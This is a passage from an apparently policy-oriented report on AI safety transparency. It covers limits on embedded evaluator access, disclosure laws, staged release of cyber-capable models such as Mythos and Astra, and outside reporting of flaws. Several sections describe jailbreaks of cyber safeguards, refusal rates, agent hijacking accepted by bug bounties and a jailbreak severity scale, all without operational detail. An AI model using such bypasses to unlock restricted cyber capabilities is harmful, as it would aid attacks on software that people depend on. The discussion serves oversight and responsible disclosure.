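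The rules on talking to staff account for much of the shortfall. According to NPR's reporting, relayed in Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, evaluators can have substantive conversations with employees on a list, but must involve management before speaking to anyone else and cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Zvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments.

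Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, said the programme treats auditors like contractors hired for specific tasks. He is in a dispute with OpenAI, but he was also the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows what outside investigators need.

Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships and that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation. It also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. That may be true, because the accord doesn't specify how independent reviews should work, but Altman promised more than the accord requires.

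Starting with a pilot is reasonable, and Apollo's terms should let it publish an unfavourable conclusion. The larger danger is that evaluators will never find the evidence to support such a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" without the necessary access and resources, or if developers give the findings little weight. Transluce's follow-up in early 2027 is supposed to have broader and deeper access, but the two sides have not settled the details. If OpenAI still limits evaluators to selected records and approved employees by then, those limits will be harder to defend as a first step.

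## What a developer's own safety report should contain

Few outsiders will get even the limited access that OpenAI has granted its evaluators. Everyone else has to judge a model mainly from documents that its developer writes. The three kinds that large developers publish are safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports.

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on severe risks. It sets out which capabilities the company would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if a model has them. A system card covers one model and usually appears on the day of release. A risk report appears periodically and covers the company's models together, including any that only its staff can use. The company uses the report to argue for a conclusion about how dangerous the models are, as Anthropic did in the reports that METR reviewed.

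Suppose a company tests whether its new model helps novices with laboratory work. The company should use its framework to set how much help would be too much, its system card to report how much the model gave, and its risk report to explain why it still considers its models safe enough, given their safeguards and who can use them. Someone who reads only the system card may see the result without knowing whether it crossed the company's limit.

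### What a reader needs to check a capability claim

A system card might state that a model "did not significantly help novices with laboratory work". A reader needs nine facts to check that claim, and a published experiment on the same question provides eight of them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do laboratory tasks with or without AI. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

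| What a reader needs | What the trial reported |
|---|---|
| Model version | The leading Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models of summer 2025, with the dates on which new ones became available |
| Safeguards on or off | Safety classifiers off |
| Test | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, three of them forming a core sequence |
| Comparison group | Novices with internet access but no AI |
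| Sample size | 77 people with AI, 76 without |
| Uncertainty | A range around each main estimate, and the trial's chance of detecting a real effect |
| Danger threshold | None |
| Who judged the result | Staff who did not know which group each sample came from |
| What was left out | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project |

GPT-5 became available only on August 7, about two weeks before the trial ended, so a company that cited the trial as evidence about GPT-5 would be claiming too much. Because the classifiers were off, the results may also overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the models.

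The comparison group matters even more. In the AI group, 5.2% of people completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the other group. Without the second figure, readers might take the first as the share of novices whom AI had made capable of completing it.

A report should also disclose any change to the test. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for success on one task after the trial had ended, but before they knew who had used AI. A company that makes such a change after seeing the results can pick the standard that gives the outcome it wants.

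A safety report should also disclose who funded the work. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design, but readers can take the connection into account only because the paper discloses it.

### How "no significant difference" and "possible uplift" can both be true

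Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, slightly higher than the other group's.

With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. "No significant difference" means only that the trial could not distinguish the effect from zero.

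The trial had too little statistical power because the work was harder than predicted. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore ran another analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They had not planned it before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But it uses much more of the data, since many people who never finished the sequence did finish some of the tasks. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

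| Measure | Success with AI relative to success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, post-hoc model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, post-hoc model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The model's estimate for a typical task is an uplift, or improvement, of about 1.4 times, with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. That probability depends on the model's assumptions and covers even tiny improvements. The interval also includes 1, which would mean no effect. (The upper limit of 2.62 appears twice by coincidence.)

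A fair summary would be: "Few novices completed the core sequence with or without mid-2025 AI models. The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it was too small to rule out substantial help from AI. A later analysis suggests that AI increased success on individual tasks about 1.4-fold, but the true effect could be anywhere from a slight reduction to a 2.6-fold increase."

A company could instead quote only the paper's main result and claim that AI gives novices no help, while a campaigner could quote only the 1.4 figure from the same paper and claim that AI makes novices 40% more likely to produce a virus.

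Whether the result is reassuring depends on the threshold, which the trial did not supply. If a company's framework treated a doubling of novices' success as dangerous, the trial could not show that these models were below that threshold, because all three intervals include 2. If the threshold were a fivefold increase, all three intervals would support the company's claim.

The summary also shouldn't apply the results to newer models or more skilled users. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. For instance, 40% of the participants with access to AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

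### What the law makes public

Little of this detail is compulsory. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and, in the last column, the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code. The text of SB 53 comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the RAISE Act amendments, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the EU safety chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

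| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model that summarises risk assessments and their results | The same, but the framework must describe the company's practices "in detail" | Summaries of the framework and of reports on models, where publication is needed to assess or reduce severe risks |
| Authorities only | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | The full framework and a report on each covered model |
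| What the company may remove from public versions | Trade secrets, and details whose release would threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break another law | The same | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

In both states these duties fall mainly on large developers. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. A system card that contains the required information counts as the transparency report.

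Both states require a company that redacts information to describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the company's reason was genuine.

Both laws require only summaries of the assessments and their results, which is a weakness because the summaries need not include a sample size, a comparison group or a margin of error. A company could probably comply by writing that its model "did not significantly help novices", as long as the sentence was not materially misleading. Both laws ban false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

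Companies have to publish little about models they use only internally. The transparency report is due when a company deploys a model, which both laws define as making it available to a third party. Until then, the public can read in the company's framework how it says it manages the risk from internal use. Summaries of its actual assessments go to the state and are exempt from public-records laws.

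In Europe, too, the authorities receive more than the public does. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice send their reports to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the public versions of the reports as high-level summaries, with an exception for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, ones already assessed.

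Confidential reports let regulators act on information that would be dangerous to publish, but the public cannot tell whether regulators have read or understood them. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour confidential disclosure, which it argues cannot build public trust by itself.

### Whether anyone checks the reports

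*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because they know the most about the technology. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. Some contributors to the guide have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the confidential summaries.

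Verification is much less developed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues also say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

California's Governor Newsom recently signed one law that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. On November 18, 2026, he recommended that the state go further by setting baseline safety standards itself and requiring independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations are only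 proposals, so for now a published report may have had no outside check.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the original limits were $10 million and $30 million. For a company above the $500 million revenue threshold, a first penalty would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The embarrassment of a public case may deter the company more than the fine.

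### What developers have published so far

Before these laws, a developer could release a model first and report on its safety later, or never. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* described two cases in May 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published its safety results, and until then outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Google had promised the Biden White House to publish reports for all significant new models, though some people argued that the promise did not cover timing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. SB 53 now requires the report by the day of release for models trained with enough computing power to be covered.

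*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the broadest measure of openness, gave developers an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including the best-known AI companies, scored in the middle.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the new edition made several criteria stricter and added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would have been about 45. But some companies in both editions also scored much lower. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31.

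The index covers much more than dangerous capabilities, including training data and computing power, so IBM's score doesn't mean its models are the safest or the best tested. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies submitted their own information, while the index's researchers compiled it for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. These scores, like those from 2024, cover models released before SB 53 took effect.

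Safety frameworks have also scored poorly. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated 12 of them against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies lost many of their points on measures that at least one competitor had already adopted.

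These scores are harsh partly because the researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. They also worked from a model framework that one of them had helped to write. They scored what companies had promised in writing, and the companies' staff may do more or less than that.

Their findings on wording are harder to dismiss. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Some weakened their commitments in later versions, and without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was justified.

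SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. But the law also gives companies a reason to stay vague. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and a loose commitment, such as a promise to "consider" something, is hard to break. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" may help if the regulator enforces it. Singer and colleagues say California still has to settle how detailed a framework must be.

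### Publishing evidence before judgments

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that checking companies' claims is premature because most claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and to publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions.

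Detailed publication helps developers learn about each other's safety methods, which they do mainly through public documents. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately, and current system cards and risk reports often lack the detail another company would need to copy a method. Publication also lets outside scientists weigh in. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain little from faster development, so they might choose a different balance between safety and speed. It also exposes weak evaluators, because outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a lenient one when the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

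The laboratory trial supports her case. If Hong and colleagues had published only their conclusion that AI "did not substantially increase" novices' success, readers could not have known how few people finished or how large an effect the trial might have missed.

Companies reply that the evidence is often the sensitive part, as Anthropic did over its redactions to METR's November report. Cotra concedes that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible, and says METR published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code.

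The reply is a strong reason to withhold test questions, transcripts and model designs, but a much weaker reason to withhold the nine facts a reader needs to check a claim. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a test had 77 participants, that its classifiers were off or that its margin of error was wide. New York could require developers to publish these details, since the RAISE Act allows the regulator to consider additional publication requirements where they would improve safety and transparency.

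## Releasing a dangerous model or result in stages

A safety report published on the day everyone gets the model gives outsiders little time to prepare. A staged release can give them more time, and researchers can restrict access to dangerous data and methods in a similar way.

### Planning the stages

A staged release needs a specific danger to justify it. For example, a developer's new model might be unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software. If the developer says only that the model is "too powerful", nobody can tell later whether the danger has passed. OpenAI's threshold for a Critical cyber capability is more useful. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out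 a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

The first users should be people who can reduce the danger. For the hospital model, software suppliers should get access before hospitals, because they can write the patches that hospitals mostly have to wait for. The suppliers also have to keep the model secure, since an attacker could steal any account that has access.

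Different users need different safeguards. A supplier's security team may have to exploit a flaw to prove that it is real, so its version of the model must allow this, and the developer can log what the team does. The public version can refuse such requests. A hospital that only needs patches may not need to prompt the model.

The developer should state publicly what it is withholding, from whom and why. Otherwise a hospital, for example, would not know to ask whether its supplier had applied for access.

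The developer should also say in advance what would make it widen or withdraw access. "When our safeguards are ready" is a weak condition, because the developer decides afterwards what counts as ready. The developer could instead promise to widen access once suppliers have patched 90% of the serious flaws it has reported, and to withdraw access if anyone finds a general way around the safeguards. It can withdraw access only while the model runs on servers it controls.

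### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early example. OpenAI feared people would use the text generator to mass-produce fake news, so it published four versions over nine months, from one with 124 million weights in February to the full model with 1.5 billion in November. Between stages, it looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers.

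By November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the next largest version, which suggested that the last stage would add little danger. OpenAI's software for detecting the full model's text was about 95% accurate, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

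OpenAI collected evidence at each stage that it could use in deciding on the next, but none of this shows that staging prevented misuse. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, and the two Brown students had replicated it before OpenAI finished releasing it. OpenAI also could not have withdrawn any version after publishing its weights.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, after accidentally exposing information about it. The company said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public.

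Instead, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair important software. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

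The announcement named the danger, the main partners and what Anthropic was withholding, but was vaguer about when Anthropic would widen access. Anthropic said it first needed to make progress on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try them on a less risky model.

#### Rules for the flaws it found

At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic said the partners had pushed for this rule because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic loosened the rule in May, letting partners share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in a letter that month that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about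 urgent cyber risks. He had a good case, since many companies outside the programme run the same software as those inside it.

Anthropic uses coordinated disclosure for flaws it finds in other people's software. It normally publishes 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if the patch comes sooner.

Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadlines for flaws it reports on or after January 1, 2027. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of sharing details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch is released, if sooner. The target is seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for more time, and Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

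Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers will soon have models that can find the same flaws, but they are hard on volunteers. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. A maintainer can probably meet a 30-day deadline for one report but may not be able to for fifty. To address this, the policy is for Anthropic to seek agreement on a manageable pace before it sends many reports to one project.

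#### How many flaws have been fixed

Finding flaws has gone much faster than fixing them. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic gave no total for the flaws its partners had fixed. It had reported 530 flaws of that severity to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75.

Anthropic also publishes running totals for open-source flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures into a security mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can be compared with the totals Anthropic (2026) gave in November.

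| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog almost tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. The backlog includes some false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an independent check. Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws without announcing it. But users remain exposed until they install a patch, and these figures don't measure how many have done so.

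#### How access widened, and how the government reversed it

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a successful attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

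Anthropic said in the same announcement that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* explains that Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied only to vetted defenders and without some key safeguards. Anthropic says testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so the work was presumably far along by June 2. Still, nobody could have told from Anthropic's stated condition that the public would get the model within days.

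On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled the models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order gave no specific reason, but that the company believed the government had learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

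That is one side of the dispute, and outsiders could not examine the government's evidence. Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost it abruptly, for reasons that neither they nor Anthropic could have checked in advance. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company later restored the model for some US organisations with the government's approval.

In August, Anthropic began extending limited use of Mythos 5 to enterprise customers. They could have it scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but could not give it other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than widening access to the model itself, because someone who receives only a patch cannot steer the model towards an attack.

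Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, and security professionals have been able to apply for one of them since October 6. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work allowed | What applicants must show | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Identity, a description of their security work and basic account security | No default limit |
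| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | A record of professional security testing, background checks and stricter controls | 75 |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test these systems, and work that the Red Team tier does not allow | 25 |

Anthropic vets applicants itself for the two lower tiers and works with the US government on the highest. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The tiers help applicants more than the original condition for widening access did, because they specify the evidence needed at each level.

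### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned the public about Astra almost four weeks before releasing it. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and promised tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations.

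On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In tests led by experts, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

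OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3 to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get the model "in the coming days". The delay frustrated some users, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon.

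The public version helps with tasks such as reviewing and patching code. It refuses more advanced requests, such as creating an exploit to demonstrate a flaw, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Daybreak customers had a version that allowed common defensive work, but Fortune (2026) reported that only certain partners would have the most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it would extend these capabilities from a small group of testers to a programme called Daybreak Blue, but did not say when or under what conditions.

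A delay of a few days leaves little time to repair software, so the public's protection depends mainly on the safeguards. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's separate filters and monitoring would have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defense.

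### Vetted access to biology research

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could alter the sequences of dangerous proteins so that companies' software for screening synthetic DNA orders sometimes missed them. Before publishing, they worked with screening providers to improve the software, though some altered sequences still got through.

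The paper describes the weakness and the fix but leaves out the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, controls access to the withheld material, which the researchers sorted into tiers by how dangerous it could be. Applicants have to state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants must agree to terms of use.

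This arrangement separates the people who decide on access from the people who did the research. Anthropic offers biologists vetted access to Mythos 5.2 through its Life Sciences Verification Program, but it both selects the users and sells the model. IBBIS has less reason to approve a doubtful applicant. However, it cannot take back what an approved scientist has learned, whereas Anthropic can close an account.

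### Whether defenders gain enough time

Staged release helps defenders only if they can fix flaws before attackers get a similar model elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI declared Astra Critical three months later, less than five months after Glasswing began.

Defenders may have kept their head start after Astra, because OpenAI, too, restricted Astra's most dangerous capabilities. The head start ends when attackers gain access to a restricted model, or when someone releases a comparable one without effective safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can control when a competitor makes such a release.

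Open-source maintainers are unlikely to patch the 4,458 outstanding flaws within Anthropic's 6 to 12 months. At their average rate from May to November, they would need almost four years, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. This estimate is rough, since some reports are mistaken and others describe minor flaws that maintainers may reasonably ignore, but it would have to be several times too high for them to finish in time.

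Organisations that control their own code can fix flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used a less capable public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Staged release has therefore probably helped companies with large security teams but given much less protection to software that depends on volunteers.

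In August, Anthropic tried to narrow that gap by announcing a further $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, including writing patches. The credits pay for use of Claude, but the scarcest resource is the time of people who can check a report and safely change the code.

### Unequal access

Selective access gives AI companies influence over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this as a new centre of power in the security industry, where success had previously depended on talent, data and infrastructure. A security firm with better staff but no access to the best model may lose customers to one that has it.

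Outsiders also struggle to find out who has access. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations could use Mythos, but Anthropic declined to name the new ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Partners' fear of becoming targets is a reasonable argument for withholding their names, but Anthropic could publish how many partners it has in each industry and country.

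Quartz reported that findings from large US banks in the programme were reaching community and regional banks outside it. Most critical infrastructure operators can now use the Defense tier, and Anthropic aims to decide on their applications within two days.

The remaining restrictions are partly political. Anthropic said in an October explanation of its access rules that it considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are sensible security criteria. But the US government helps to review every application for the highest tier, and it may have reasons other than security to refuse a foreign electricity company that wants to test its grid at that level.

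### Whether the danger is real or good marketing

Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing the details.

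VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, tried to check the claims from public records. It searched the CVE catalogue, the standard list of known software flaws, and found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 40 credited Anthropic's researchers, and only one was explicitly attributed to Glasswing.

The small number of early public entries is what one would expect if Anthropic was keeping flaws secret until maintainers fixed them. By November, Anthropic counted 230 CVE records among its findings. Outside Anthropic, Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of Firefox. That is evidence of a large improvement over Anthropic's previous model, but it doesn't settle Schneier's point about competitors' models.

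Anthropic also lets others check some of its claims later. It publishes a hash of each finding, which is a short code computed from the details. Any change to the details would change the code. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that it matches the published one. Until then, the hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real or serious. The commitment dates also don't prove when Anthropic found something, because they come from its own records and can be earlier than the date the hash appeared.

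Published figures can make the same project look like a failure or a modest success, depending on the denominator. Five months into Glasswing, VulnCheck calculated that only 0.8% of the findings had been fixed, but its total included thousands of possible flaws that nobody had yet checked or reported. By November, maintainers had patched 1.7% of all the possible flaws Anthropic's models had found and 12% of those Anthropic had reported. The 12% figure better measures how maintainers respond, and the 1.7% figure measures how much of the models' output has made software safer so far.

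### Unauthorised access

A restricted model can still reach the wrong people through an approved user. Even METR, a small organisation that specialises in AI risk, had its key for public models stolen. To reduce this risk, Anthropic requires Red Team and Specialized applicants to use organisation-controlled devices and log-in methods that resist phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing their passwords.

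An attacker could also try to extract the restricted capabilities from the public version. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so a jailbreak that defeated all of Fable's cyber safeguards would give an ordinary customer much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted defenders. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. It tries to detect attacks quickly and to make broad jailbreaks difficult to develop. By default, it keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks.

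Each wider stage adds people who could misuse the model or lose control of an account, so the developer needs to know what happened at the previous stage before expanding access. Anthropic reports the number of flaws it has found and the number that maintainers have patched. To judge whether the next stage is safe, outsiders would also need to know how often approved users misuse their access and how many accounts the developer has closed, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has committed to publishing either figure.

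## Reporting a flaw found from outside

Outsiders can also find a flaw in a model that is already on sale. They can report it through coordinated disclosure, telling the developer privately before they publish.

The university team that got a chatbot to answer dangerous questions about viruses knows roughly what to tell each audience, but it still has to collect evidence without causing harm and find someone at the company who will act on it. It may also have to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

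### Collecting enough evidence and no more

The team should stop testing once it can show that the flaw exists. Anthropic's policy for its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, allows researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it. They must not keep any data they come across, and they must report any they see by accident. A few dangerous answers are usually enough to prove a flaw in a chatbot, and the team can black out the dangerous parts before sending them.

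The team should count its failed attempts as well as its successes. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of text that hijacks a customer's AI agent, but only if the hijacking works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). If the true success rate is 60%, someone who repeats the test 20 times still has about a 13% chance of seeing fewer than 10 successes. If the report includes the team's own count, such as 12 successes in 20 attempts, the company has a reason to run more tests before it closes the case.

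For each attempt, the report should give the date, the model's name and version, its settings, and how the team accessed it. People can use Claude on Anthropic's website, through an API, or inside another company's product, and Longpre and colleagues report that developers need to know which. Developers also need the user's location, because local laws differ. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name, so the team should add the rest. The report should also state whether the team has told anyone else or plans to publish soon. Recipients use this information to decide which reports to handle first, but of the forms Longpre and colleagues compared, only CERT/CC's and Google's ask for it.

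The team should explain why it thinks the flaw is serious, because developers grade reports themselves and often keep their criteria secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a flaw in one developer's top grade might barely interest another. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack skills, and the team could adapt its four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
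- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

The answer to the first question can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

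### When keeping the evidence may be a crime

Some evidence is illegal to possess whatever the reason for having it. The main example is child sexual abuse material, including images made by AI. A researcher who saves such an image to prove that a safeguard failed may commit an offence, and may commit another by sending it to the developer.

Someone who suspects that an image generator can produce this material should not try to prove it. If an image appears unexpectedly, they should stop, avoid copying or forwarding it, and ask a lawyer or the authority that handles such reports what to do about anything already saved on the device. A written description of what happened may be enough for the developer to investigate.

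Few reporting systems warn people about this. Of the 12 that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, gave specific guidance. Google's programme for reporting security flaws at least directs researchers to a separate form for illegal content.

### Finding a channel that accepts the flaw

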